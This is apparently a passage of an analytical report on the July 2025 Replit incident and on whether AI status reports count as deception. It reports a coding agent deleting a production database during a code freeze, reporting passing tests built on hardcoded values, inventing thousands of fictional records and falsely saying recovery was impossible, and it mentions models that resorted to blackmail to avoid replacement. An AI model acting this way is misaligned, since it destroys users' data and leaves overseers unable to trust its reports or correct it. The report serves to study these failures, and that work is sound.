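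His theory, however, weakens the claim that "it lied on purpose". On the podcast he described asking Claude whether an agent could ever be trusted with production data. It answered "Of course not", and he pointed out that it might have said yes just to make him happy. The same doubt applies to the confession, because a model that tends to give users the answer they are looking for will probably admit to deliberate lying if a user keeps insisting that it lied. By Lemkin's three-step rule, whatever the agent "finally" admitted under repeated questioning deserves less trust than its first answer.

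In practice, he treated the lying as a risk of using the tool. He said that if you can't trust someone very smart on your team, you either fire them or put them on the tightest possible leash. He chose the second option. SFist reports that he intended to keep using Replit's app, although he was no fan of the company.

### Readings that blamed someone else

The Stack was much less sympathetic to Lemkin. Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, but he had believed the model instead of reading the guide. The Stack wondered whether he was gullible, trolling for engagement, or foolish enough to think that scolding a language model like a wayward employee would help. It also doubted that a quickly built pet project should be called "production", and called the affair a storm in a teacup.

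The criticism is partly fair, since the guide was available and correct. But the passage The Stack quotes ends by saying that a rollback affects "your entire development environment", and Lemkin didn't know that his development and production databases were the same. Even a careful reader might have been unsure whether the guide's promise covered his case. He also didn't believe the agent for long, since the rollback worked by the next day. Whether he was careless doesn't settle whether the agent lied, because a user can carelessly believe either a lie or an honest mistake.

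The most useful alternative explanation came from Torsten Volk, an analyst at Enterprise Strategy Group, who told TechTarget that the model "does not know what it doesn't know" and predicts what sounds right. This fits the claim about recovery well, because the agent lacked Replit's documentation and gave an answer that is true of some other systems. It fits the test reports less well. If the agent wrote convenient values into a test and then reported a pass, missing documentation wouldn't explain the report, because the agent had recently produced those values itself.

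TechTarget also compared the incident to a June 2025 Anthropic report, in which models resorted to blackmail and leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The parallel is loose, because those harmful acts served an identifiable goal, and it's hard to see what a coding agent would gain from telling its user that his data was gone for good.

Others thought the arguments about the AI's honesty let Replit off too lightly. Richard Bird of the security company Singulr AI told CPO Magazine that it was "unconscionable" to wait until 30 million people had signed up before separating development and production databases. He called the incident a "self-inflicted wound" that ordinary engineering practice would have prevented. A reader commenting under the Tom's Hardware article asked how an AI could "panic" at all, and whether "bugs" wasn't still the right word.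 Another replied that a model asked for its reasoning produces a plausible excuse based on the many excuses for failure in its training text. That was a guess, but it is a reasonable objection to headlines that treated the agent's apology as a reliable account.

heise came closest to reporting the events without deciding the question. Its opening has the service making "false statements", it puts "lied" in quotation marks and attributes the charge to Lemkin, and it says of the claim about backups only that the AI "was also wrong about this". Even so, its summary of Lemkin's complaint has the AI concealing bugs. Ordinary verbs for a false report nearly all carry some suggestion about motive, and a reporter has to work to avoid them.

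### How incident catalogues recorded the case

Researchers who study AI failures often start from catalogues of incidents, so a catalogue's wording can stay in use after news coverage ends. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the event to 18 July 2025 and attaches five press reports, three of which accuse the AI of lies or fibs in their headlines. The entry's own description is more careful, saying that the agent "reportedly" deleted the database, "reportedly" produced fabricated test results and fake data, and "incorrectly claimed rollback was impossible", which delayed recovery. It doesn't mention lying, denial or a cover-up, but it does mention "significant data loss" without adding that Lemkin recovered the data.

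The entry also carries machine-assigned labels from an MIT classification of AI risks. They put the case under "Lack of capability or robustness" and mark the intent as "Unintentional". The intent label records whether the sources present the risk as an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Because one label covers both the deletion and what the agent said afterwards, it can't distinguish an accidental deletion from a knowing misreport, and it isn't a finding that the agent did not lie. The classification has a separate category for misinformation, which the machine did not assign.

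The OECD's monitor collects and classifies news reports automatically, and its summary of the Replit case, marked as AI-generated, includes the cover-up. The explanation below it attributes the harm to the AI system's "malfunction", which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate attempt to hide an error. The page warns readers not to report its contents as the official views of the OECD or its members. A count of AI deception cases based on the OECD summaries would probably include Replit, but one based on the AI Incident Database's labels would not.

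## What Replit said and what it changed

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, answered Lemkin on X on Sunday 20 July 2025. Athrappully quotes him saying that he had contacted Lemkin "the moment I saw this on Friday morning", so by his own account he knew about the deletion for two days before he commented publicly. His post mixed features that Replit already had with fixes it was rolling out and fixes it had only planned.

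### Masad's statement

Masad made seven points:

1. The agent, working in development, had deleted data from the production database. This was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".
2. Over the weekend, Replit had started to roll out an automatic separation of development and production databases, to prevent such deletions "categorically".
3. Staging environments, where developers try out a new version under realistic conditions before customers see it, were in the works.
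4. Replit had backups, and a user could restore a whole project with one click if the agent made a mistake.
5. The agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", in the words TechTarget quotes. An update would make it search Replit's documentation.
6. Replit had heard the complaints about code freezes and was working on a mode for planning or chat only.
7. Replit would refund Lemkin "for the trouble" and conduct a postmortem, a review of what had gone wrong.

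The one-click restore that Masad told users about already existed. Replit had announced a way to move through a project's history and "recover from missteps" in its release notes of 16 May 2025. The company's agent had wrongly told Lemkin that this feature would not help him.

Masad accepted fault for the deletion in the post, which NDTV called an apology, but his phrase "should never be possible" describes a flaw in the platform's design. In the passages that news outlets quoted, he doesn't mention the invented people or the false test reports, although Lemkin had complained about both before he lost the database.

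### The interview and the postmortem

Masad also gave an interview to Fast Company, which ran it with "What really happened" in the headline. The opening, as quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, presents the episode as a warning that vibe coders might "overestimate or misunderstand the real capabilities" of coding agents. This suited Replit because it moved some of the responsibility to the user. Yet Briefly's *Replit CEO*, a short summary of the article, also describes the agent as trying to conceal its error. If the summary is faithful, even an article based on an interview with Replit's chief executive repeated the cover-up claim.

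It is unclear whether Replit published the postmortem. The closest thing to one is a July 2025 post on the company's blog, which is 589 words long according to Plushcap's third-party summary, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*. The post names Lemkin and covers checkpoints, separate databases, better use of documentation and the planned chat-only mode. The summary mentions no reconstruction of the session, and a post of that length would have had little room for one.

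A proper postmortem could have answered the questions that Lemkin's screenshots leave open, because Replit could check the full record of the session. Without that record, outsiders have to take Masad's explanation largely on trust.

### What missing documentation would explain

Masad's explanation fits the agent's false claim about rollbacks well, but the missing documents he called "internal" seem to have been public. The Stack found the passage that would have corrected the agent in Replit's public quick-start guide. The fix that Replit shipped on 1 August gave the agent access to the "full Replit Docs", according to Replit's release notes. This makes the explanation easier to believe, since it requires only an ordinary oversight, but it also reflects worse on the company.

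Missing documentation explains why the agent didn't have the right answer, but not why it gave a definite wrong one. It could have told Lemkin that it didn't know, or suggested that he try the rollback. It also claimed to have destroyed all the database versions. It may have inferred this from its mistaken belief about rollbacks, but this was a claim about its own actions, which product documentation would not have covered.

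The explanation doesn't account for the test reports or the invented people, because the facts about them come from the session, not from a manual. If those facts had dropped out of the agent's context, a documentation search wouldn't have brought them back.

Researchers could test Masad's explanation by asking the same agent about recovery with and without the documentation. If the agent gave the false answer only without the documentation, that would support his explanation of the rollback claim but would not address the other complaints.

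SFist reports that Replit also attributed the claim to "hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a model generates without a basis in its sources. SFist quotes only that word, so it's hard to know who at the company used it or how much they meant it to cover. The term is compatible with the missing documentation, but it names the kind of error without explaining it. Applying it to the test reports as well would require knowing that the agent didn't have the real results in its context.

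Both sides had an interest in how people understood the story. Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and, according to Lemkin's figure in The Register, had more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue. A company can fix missing documentation within weeks, but a model that deceives customers is a much worse problem, particularly when another company makes the model, as Anthropic did here.

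Lemkin was posting a daily challenge to a large audience, and his post about the deletion had almost 2.5 million views by the time Athrappully wrote. His company, SaaStr, runs a community and events for software founders. An agent that lied made a better story than a founder who didn't know his test and live data shared a database, although SaaStr does admit, under the words "Our fault?", that he didn't know.

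These interests are a reason to seek confirmation of both accounts, but not to dismiss either. Masad confirmed the deletion and Lemkin announced that the rollback had worked, though each statement hurt the speaker's own side.

### Separate databases

Replit introduced the database separation on Monday 21 July, the day after Masad's statement, according to HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode*. It began as a beta for new apps, and Replit promised to migrate existing apps automatically, according to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that developers using this first version had to move database changes into production by hand.

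At least one existing customer was confused to see the new label before getting the new protection. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, a user asks why a database full of live data from real users is now labeled "Development Database" when there is no production database to be found. Another user replies that only the interface has changed so far and that the migration should follow soon.

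An app finds its database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which holds the database's address. According to Replit's 2026 documentation, this setting has one value in the workspace, where the agent runs, and another in the published app. If an agent ran `npm run db:push` today in a standard project, the command would reach the development database. The agent could still empty that database, but the customers' data would be in a separate one.

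Changes to the structure of the database reach production only when the user publishes:

1. Replit uses drizzle-kit, a tool from the Drizzle toolkit that Lemkin's project also used, to apply the differences between the two databases.
2. The publishing screen flags any change that could remove data.
3. The user can try the app on a temporary copy of production with the changes already applied. This "publish preview" is the closest current equivalent of the staging environments that Masad promised.
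4. Replit applies the changes to the live database after the user approves them.

Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* describes the use of drizzle-kit as deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result. The language model doesn't improvise the steps that alter live data.

The protection has gaps. A user can approve a destructive change without reading the warning. If a user renames a column but doesn't confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the column's data. Replit's separation also doesn't protect an outside database that an app uses through connection details the user has saved in the project, so the user has to restrict access to that database in some other way.

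Under Replit's legacy system, a copied app kept the original's database address, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his data.

SaaStr's article states that separating the development and production databases would have kept the executive records safe, but that is true only if the records had been in the production database. Under the current design, an app gets a production database when the user first publishes it. If someone spends nine days building an app with real contacts in the development database and hasn't published it yet, the agent can still delete those contacts.

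Separating the development and production databases also does not stop an agent from inventing people. The fictional records stay out of the live data at first, but some users can choose to copy development data into production when they publish. Replit warns that this data may include test accounts and sample records. A user who believed that 4,000 fictional people were real could copy them into production by ticking a box.

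### Restoring lost data

Checkpoints and backups make a deletion much less serious, though they don't prevent one. The main change since July 2025 is that users who lose live data need the point-in-time restore instead of an ordinary rollback.

Replit also made recovery easier to find. Its *August 8, 2025* release notes announced suggestions for when to roll back. If these appear at the right moment, the user doesn't have to ask the agent whether recovery is possible. When an entire production database is removed, Replit now keeps it for seven days, during which the user can ask the support team to restore it.

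### Documentation and access to the facts

The documentation fix works by putting the relevant page into the agent's context before it answers. How well this works depends on whether the agent has to search, because an agent that can search but doesn't may give the same confident guess as before. SaaStr describes the agent's access to documentation as "mandatory", but in its release notes of 1 August, Replit announced only that the agent has access. The documentation also has to be current, because Replit's rollback rules have changed since the incident and an agent using an old page would now make the opposite mistake.

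Access to the live data may improve the agent's accuracy as much as access to the manual does. For most apps, the agent can now check a read-only copy of the live data when a user asks whether the customer records still exist. It still has to run the query and report the result correctly, and very recent changes can take a moment to appear in the copy.

Replit's documentation also says users can check without the agent by opening the production database and looking for something they recently created in the live app, such as an order. This is more reliable for anyone who already doubts the agent's reports.

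Replit made another change that may help with reports of finished work. In its *September 19, 2025* release notes, it introduced four levels of autonomy for the agent. At the lowest level, the agent only carries out a task list. At the next it also reviews the code, and at the one above that it reviews the whole app. More review should catch more bugs before the agent reports success. But Replit doesn't claim in the notes that it makes the reports more truthful, and an agent reviewing its own work can also misreport the review.

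### Plan Mode

Replit introduced Plan Mode on 5 September 2025, about seven weeks after Masad's statement. The user discusses the project with the agent and draws up a task list, then switches to build mode to have the agent carry it out. According to *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode* (Sawers, 2025), the agent can help with design and organise the work in this mode without altering the project's code or data.

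In the forum thread *New agent Build & Plan modes*, one user reports asking the agent about the new mode and concludes that it is "NOT 100% guaranteed to prevent code changes" and therefore too dangerous to use. The agent cited Replit's documentation in its answer, so the documentation lookup may have been working as intended. But the user was relying on the agent's account of its own limits, which is roughly how Lemkin came to believe that his data was gone.

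A later bug gave users a better reason to worry, and it could mislead them without a language model saying anything false. On 3 April 2026 Replit announced that Plan Mode now activated correctly when someone switched it on after the first message of a conversation. Until then, the product had "silently ignored" the switch. A user who turned on Plan Mode halfway through a session, perhaps because the agent had started making unwanted changes, would have believed that the code was safe when it wasn't.

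The table sets the main changes against the failures of July 2025.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Does it prevent destruction? | Does it make reports more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | The agent deleted live data | Yes, for data in Replit's production database | No |
| Warnings, preview and approval before publishing | A change to the database's structure wipes live data | Usually, if the user heeds the warnings | No, but the user can test the app directly |
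| Checkpoints and restores | Data is lost after a mistake | No, but the user can often reverse the loss | No |
| Documentation lookup | The agent wrongly ruled out a rollback | No | Yes, about Replit's own features |
| Read-only access to live data | The agent misdescribes the state of the database | The access itself can't cause damage | Yes, if the agent runs the query |
| Plan Mode | The agent made changes during a freeze | Yes, while it is on and working | No |
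| Reviews at higher autonomy levels | The agent reported broken work as finished | No | Possibly |

Most of the strong protections are against the deletion of data. Replit announced no specific remedy for false test results or for invented records passed off as real. Its engineers could stop the agent from accessing a database, but no comparable permission setting stops a model from generating a false sentence.

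### Lemkin's verdict

Lemkin's first public reaction was warm. He replied "Mega improvements - love it!" to Masad on 20 July, though he also complained that day that the agent had broken another freeze. Two days earlier he had written that he would never trust Replit again, and two days later he was using it again, partly because he knew it and partly because he didn't expect other platforms to be much better.

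He told Nolan that the changes were "good, important steps on a journey", but that vibe-coded apps were "not quite there today" for many commercial uses. In a longer assessment of each fix, SaaStr says that separate databases would have prevented the loss, and that documentation "might" prevent misinformation like that which nearly convinced Lemkin's team the data was gone for good. SaaStr also asks for complete logs of what an agent does and for human review of code, neither of which was in Masad's statement.

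His main objection was that a planning mode "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". Tom's Hardware drew the opposite conclusion from Masad's statement and wrote that a code freeze "should also actually stick" in future.

Which of them is right depends on what the user wants to freeze. Plan Mode, when it works, suits someone who wants to stop all changes and keep talking to the agent, and SaaStr concedes that it would have helped. Separating the databases also keeps changes to the structure of the live database from taking effect until the user publishes. But Lemkin was trying to finish an app, and someone doing that often wants the agent to repair one page and leave the rest alone. The agent has to be in build mode to edit that page, so Plan Mode can't protect the finished pages while it works. Unless the user has some other way to lock those pages, the freeze is still a request typed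 into the chat, which had failed to stop the agent in Lemkin's case.

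## Whether a false status report is deception

Replit could change its product without deciding whether its agent had lied. The answer depends on how lying is defined, and definitions differ mostly in what they require of the speaker. Philosophers usually define lying as requiring the speaker to believe that the statement is false. Because nobody can inspect a model's beliefs with much confidence, some AI researchers drop that requirement and look for patterns in the model's behaviour instead.

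### Lying and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a survey of the philosophical debate, breaks the traditional definition of lying into four conditions:

1. The speaker makes a statement, in words or other conventional signs.
2. The speaker believes the statement to be false.
3. The speaker addresses it to another person.
4. The speaker intends that person to believe that it is true.

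A true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false and is trying to mislead. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade really is in the cemetery. Conversely, someone who passes on a falsehood they believe hasn't lied. Showing that the Replit agent was wrong about rollbacks therefore doesn't show that it lied about them.

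On this definition, nobody can lie by leaving something out. A true statement made in order to mislead, which philosophers call a palter, is not a lie either. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before. The agent's message that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data" has the same form. If the agent had its own command in its context and meant to hide it, the message was a palter. The message is the best evidence that the agent concealed the deletion, but it is not evidence of a lie in the traditional sense.

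Deception differs from lying in that it has to succeed. On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A person can deceive without saying anything, for example by packing a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief. In the same way, an agent that filled a contacts table with 4,000 invented people could deceive a user even if it never wrote a sentence about them.

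A few philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, hold that deception can be unintentional. By their standard, the agent deceived Lemkin for as long as he believed what it said about rollbacks. But the same standard implies that anyone who gives wrong directions in good faith deceives whoever believes them, and many philosophers prefer to say that such a person misleads rather than deceives.

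Philosophers also dispute whether a liar has to intend to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated but denies it to a dean who already knows, because the dean punishes only students who confess. The student doesn't expect or want the dean to believe him, yet he seems to be lying. Carson replaces the intention to deceive with a warrant, which means that the speaker makes the statement in a setting where it counts as a guarantee of its truth. This suits status reports, because users rely on them whatever is going on inside the model. But the problem of belief remains, because Carson still requires that the speaker believe the statement is false or probably false, or at least not believe it is true.

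### Deception as a pattern of behaviour

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception without requiring that an AI system literally have beliefs or goals. Under this definition, a system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The false beliefs must not be a coincidence, and the outcome is usually related to how the developers trained the system. The paper explicitly distinguishes deception from confabulation by inaccurate chatbots.

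One of the clearest cases in "AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" is CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend England there, and once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that it was ready to attack. The order of the messages rules out a change of mind, and the false promise clearly served the goal of winning the game. The Replit case has no full transcript, and it is not obvious what outcome a false report would have served.

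Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user regardless of accuracy, is closer to what a coding agent might do, and Park and colleagues count it as deception. If users or developers reward an agent during training for reports that please people, it might learn to report success too often. Its false reports would then be deceptive in Park and colleagues' sense even if the model had no beliefs.

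The definition becomes broad if almost any outcome counts. Park and colleagues also count a model as deceptive when it repeats a popular misconception, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, because its training rewarded it for imitating human text. By that reasoning, an agent that writes "all tests pass" because developers usually write this at the end of a job would be deceptive too. Almost any recurrent error by a language model would qualify, which would leave little distinction between deception and confabulation. The definition is more useful if the outcome must be more specific than producing typical text.

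A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its formal definition on signalling theory, which comes from the study of animal deception. This is another way to define deception without first settling what the deceiver thinks.

### Indifference and confabulation

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech that shows no concern for the truth. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher 2024) gives four conditions for it, following a summary by Andreas Stokke. The first three are that the bullshitter doesn't care whether what she says is true, doesn't care what her audience believes about it, and intends the audience to think she isn't bullshitting. The fourth is that bullshitting and lying are incompatible. Fisher's example is a visiting politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing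 or caring whether they do.

Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as writing that what the bullshitter "does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. A liar, by contrast, misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that language models produce text that looks truthful without any concern for the truth. They call this bullshit, rather than "lying" or "hallucinating", because both of those terms imply some concern with the truth. Bullshit is hard, in their terms, if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's attitude to truth, and soft otherwise. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, but think it produces the hard kind only if it has intentions, perhaps because of how its makers designed it.

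Fisher agrees with much of this, but objects that even soft bullshit requires a speaker. The wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. If a language model has no mental states, it may not be saying anything either, and then it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. She therefore proposes a test that a mindless system can meet, which is whether it gives a factual answer to a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true.

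Fisher also argues that models don't have to behave this way. In October 2023 ChatGPT answered one of her prompts with a detailed story about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond. In November it answered the same prompt by stating that there was no record of such an incident. She doesn't know what changed, but it looked to her as though ChatGPT had begun to check its answers.

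Her test suits coding agents better than the argument of Hicks and colleagues, who were describing chatbots that produce plausible text. A coding agent can run a command, read the output and write a different report depending on the result. An agent that does this doesn't seem "indifferent to truth". If it skips the check, the session log will have no tool call for it. But the log can't show that a check influenced the report, because an agent can run the tests and then ignore the result.

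To confabulate, a speaker must give a false account that fills a gap in their knowledge, without knowing that it is false. Bullshit, by contrast, can be true, and people can bullshit about things they could easily look up. But the two often overlap in language models. A model does both when it has no information about a feature and writes a confident wrong answer without checking.

### A definition in symbols

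*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors, proposes a formal definition of deception. It defines belief and intention entirely by what an agent would do in different circumstances. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and tests it on two small games.

In one game, a signaller S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which it is. S either defends or retreats, and a target T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

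S does best by defending every time, and T's best reply is to attack only if S retreats. A weak S that defends gets 2 points because T leaves it alone. If it retreated honestly, T would attack and it would get only 1.

Let φ be the proposition that S is strong. Write *D* for what an agent actually does, *D*(φ) for what it would do if it observed that φ was true, and *D*(¬φ) for what it would do if it observed that φ was false. The agent believes φ if

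*D* = *D*(φ) and *D*(φ) ≠ *D*(¬φ)

An agent believes φ if it acts as though φ were true and would have acted differently if it had seen that φ was false. Here φ is the claim that S is strong. When S is weak, T falsely believes φ, because T holds back but would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak.

S intends to cause T's decision if S would be willing to follow a different policy if that decision were guaranteed anyway. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S could retreat and get 2 + 1 = 3 points instead of 2, so it would switch to the honest policy. S therefore defends in order to stop T from attacking.

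With these two notions, S deceives T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

A weak S meets all three conditions. It doesn't believe φ, because it defends regardless of whether it observes that it is strong or weak, so *D*(φ) = *D*(¬φ). By the same test, it doesn't believe that it is weak either, even though it has observed that it is. The definition can therefore be used to identify deception without showing that the deceiver knew the truth, so it is less demanding in this respect than the traditional definition.

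Suppose a coding agent tells its user that the unit tests pass. The user believes this if he carries on building but would have stopped to make repairs had he seen a failure. The agent does not believe it if it would have written the same report whatever the tests showed. The agent intends the user to carry on if it would have reported honestly in a case where he would carry on whatever it said.

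An experimenter with the full session could test this by swapping the test result in the agent's context to see whether the report changed, then telling the agent in advance that the user would carry on whatever it reported. The main difficulty is that nobody can write down a commercial coding agent's payoffs, as Sahbane and colleagues did for their players. Their program also checks every possible starting situation, which they concede might become intractable outside small games.

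### The six items against the definitions

The table applies these definitions to the six pieces of evidence from July 2025. "Cannot be known" means the public evidence doesn't settle the matter, though Replit's session log might. The column on unchecked assertion uses Fisher's version of Frankfurt's idea because that version doesn't depend on whether a model can have attitudes.

| Item | Lie | Functional deception | Unchecked assertion | Confabulation | Formal definition |
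|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reports of working code and passing tests | Cannot be known | Cannot be known | Cannot be known | Cannot be known | Cannot be known |
| 2. The apology email | Not met by what it left out | Cannot be known | Cannot be known | Not met by what it left out | Cannot be known |
| 3. The 4,000 fictional records | Not met by the records alone | Cannot be known | Not met by the records alone | Cannot be known | Cannot be known |
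| 4. The "yes" | Not met | Not met | Cannot be known | Not met | Not met |
| 5. The claim that recovery was impossible | Not met, if Masad is right | Cannot be known | Met, if Masad is right | Met, if Masad is right | Cannot be known |
| 6. The "panicked" account | Cannot be known | Cannot be known | Cannot be known | Cannot be known | Cannot be known |

The "yes" is the easiest of the agent's statements to defend. It gave Lemkin a true belief, so it can't have deceived him. It could be a lie like the one in Sartre's story only if the agent believed it had not deleted the database, and nothing suggests it believed that. It may still have been an unchecked assertion, right only by luck, if the agent agreed with Lemkin's accusation without looking at the log.

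The fictional records are not statements or answers to a question, so they can't be lies unless the agent presented them as records of real people. They could still be deceptive, for the same reason as the packed bag. It isn't clear what would make the "panicked" account true or false, so none of the definitions can be applied to it.

It is mostly unknown whether the agent engaged in functional deception, which requires a pattern of producing false beliefs. One message or one user's week with the agent isn't enough to establish that pattern.

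### The rollback claim

Whether the agent lied when it said recovery was impossible depends on whether it believed otherwise. If Masad was right about the missing documentation, and the agent had no other way to learn that recovery was possible, it couldn't have believed its answer was false.

The agent may even have had some basis for its claim. Lemkin had tried to roll back to good code earlier that week and failed. If that attempt was in the agent's context, it could have led the agent to predict another failure, although a failed code rollback isn't much evidence that a database rollback would fail.

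The agent's other messages are consistent with a mistaken belief that the data was gone. It described the loss as permanent and its own conduct as extreme. If it had known the rollback would work and wanted to look better, it would have had good reason to say so.

It is also hard to find an outcome that would make the agent's claim about recovery functional deception. The best candidate is sycophancy, since Lemkin was already treating the loss as a catastrophe and an agent inclined to agree with its user might have agreed with that too. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by asking agents the same recovery question in calm and angry tones.

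Lemkin had a false belief, as the formal definition requires, for as long as he took the agent's word that a rollback was impossible. The obstacle to calling the answer deception is the definition's intention condition. There's no reason to think the agent would have told him that a rollback was possible if he had been certain to give up on the data anyway, so there's no sign that it gave the false answer to make him give up.

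Unchecked assertion fits best, because Lemkin asked a factual question and the agent gave a definite answer, apparently without consulting the guide or trying the feature. Confabulation also fits, because the answer filled a gap left by the missing documentation.

The agent's further claim to have destroyed all versions of the database is harder to judge. Its command record, if still in the context, would have shown one destructive command and presumably none aimed at the backups. If the agent inferred the claim from its mistake about rollbacks, it reasoned carelessly. The claim also exaggerated the agent's own guilt, which a liar would be unlikely to do.

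### The false test reports

The reports of working code and passing tests are a stronger case for deception, because the agent may have had the correct information in its context. The published evidence fits several accounts of what happened, and whether the reports were deceptive depends on which account is correct.

If the agent never ran the tests, its report that they passed would be an unchecked assertion, like its claim about the rollback. The test report would be worse because it implies that somebody ran the tests, and because the agent could have seen that its context contained no test command, unless the harness had compacted that part of the session. The agent could not have learned from its context how Replit's rollback worked.

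Suppose instead that the tests ran and failed, and the agent reported a pass, contradicting a result in its context. This is the only case in which the agent might have lied in the full traditional sense, though it could also have misread the output. Its next actions would help to distinguish the two. If it repaired the failed function while telling Lemkin that everything worked, it was acting on a failure it had not reported. If it moved on to the next feature, it probably missed the failure.

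Given the agent's reported admission about hardcoded data, the best-supported account is that it wrote convenient values into the tests and they passed. In that case, its report that the tests passed was true. The user's false belief was that the code worked, which people naturally infer from passing tests. If the agent intended him to infer this, the report was a palter (a true statement meant to mislead) and therefore deception on the traditional definition.

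This history fits functional deception well, even without intention. The outcome the agent pursues would be a passing test, which developers commonly reward in training. An agent that produces passing tests without working code will regularly mislead its users, and their false beliefs follow from what it optimises for. Confirming this would require seeing the same model do it across many sessions. Lemkin's complaints cover several days, so they describe more than a single slip, but they all concern one project and one increasingly angry user.

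### Does it matter what the agent intended?

Someone who loses a week's work to a false report may not care what the model believed. Park and colleagues take a similar view for policy. They argue that what matters for reducing risk is whether an AI system shows patterns of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human, and that definitional debates "will provide little comfort" if AI undermines trust in the meantime.

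For users, it usually makes little difference whether a false report is a mistake or a lie. Lemkin needed to check the agent's reports in either case, and clicking through the app would have shown him that they were false.

The right remedy for a developer depends on why the agent made the false report. Replit's documentation lookup addresses ignorance, but an agent that reports a pass when its context contains a failed test would need changes in training, or a harness that runs the tests itself and shows the user the result. If the cause is a learned habit of reporting success, adding more documentation will not stop the false reports.

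The two causes also predict different errors. Ignorance should produce both overly optimistic and overly pessimistic mistakes, while a habit that serves an outcome should produce mistakes that favour that outcome, probably more of them where nobody checks. The Replit agent was too optimistic about the tests and too pessimistic about recovery. This is evidence against a single motive for all its mistakes and suggests at least two causes, but the agent may still have had a motive for the test reports.

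### Can a model believe anything?

The opposite argument is that a language model can't lie because it has no beliefs. The traditional definition of lying seems to support this. Its first condition is that the speaker makes a statement, and on a commonly accepted account reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, making a statement requires beliefs about language and an intention to be understood. A system with no mental states would fail that condition.

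Park and colleagues answer with functionalism, which they call the dominant view in philosophy and cognitive science. On this view, a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. Mammals, birds and octopuses, for example, all feel pain despite having very different brains. On one version of functionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. If beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour better than anything else does, that is a good reason to think the system has them.

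Park and colleagues admit that some functionalists have stricter requirements. Jerry Fodor required internal states that have meaning and cause behaviour, and nobody has settled whether language models have such states. Others hold that a model merely plays roles, as an actor does. Park and colleagues reply that this changes little, because a model can learn to play a deceptive role, and the people it misleads are no better off.

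The functionalist answer works better for coding agents than for chatbots. Language models may look like a poor fit for theories that base belief on action, since the models only write text. But a coding agent also edits files and runs commands, so its actions can be compared with its reports. If an agent repairs a function it has just described as working, the repair is much better evidence of what it believes than anything it could write about itself.

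But functionalists can attribute a belief to an agent only if it behaves consistently. If the agent gives one answer when Lemkin asks neutrally and another when he asks angrily, no stable belief explains both. The fragments he published don't include the same question asked in different ways, so they provide little evidence of consistency. The functionalist argument therefore shows that a coding agent could lie, but not that this one did.

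### What one session can show

The best case for caution is *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. It appeared in July 2025, the month of the deletion, but is not about Replit. They criticise research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers didn't intend, and compare that research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

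Researchers at the time were impressed by anecdotes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and tallied all of another chimpanzee's exchanges with its trainers. When he played back the videos, he found that the trainers were prompting the signs without realising it. The animal's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. The evidence fitted the simpler explanation that the chimpanzee had learned to get food by making plenty of signs.

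Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming makes several mistakes: it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and describes behaviour in terms of what a model "wants" or "knows". They say an agent deceives someone only if it misleads them with false information while "privately maintaining an accurate representation of the true state of affairs". Researchers who can't establish both should be careful about using words like "deceive".

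The Replit evidence doesn't meet this standard because Lemkin's question about the deletion and his accusations of lying both suggested the answers he got, much as the trainers' gestures did in Terrace's study. The prompts he didn't publish may also have suggested answers.

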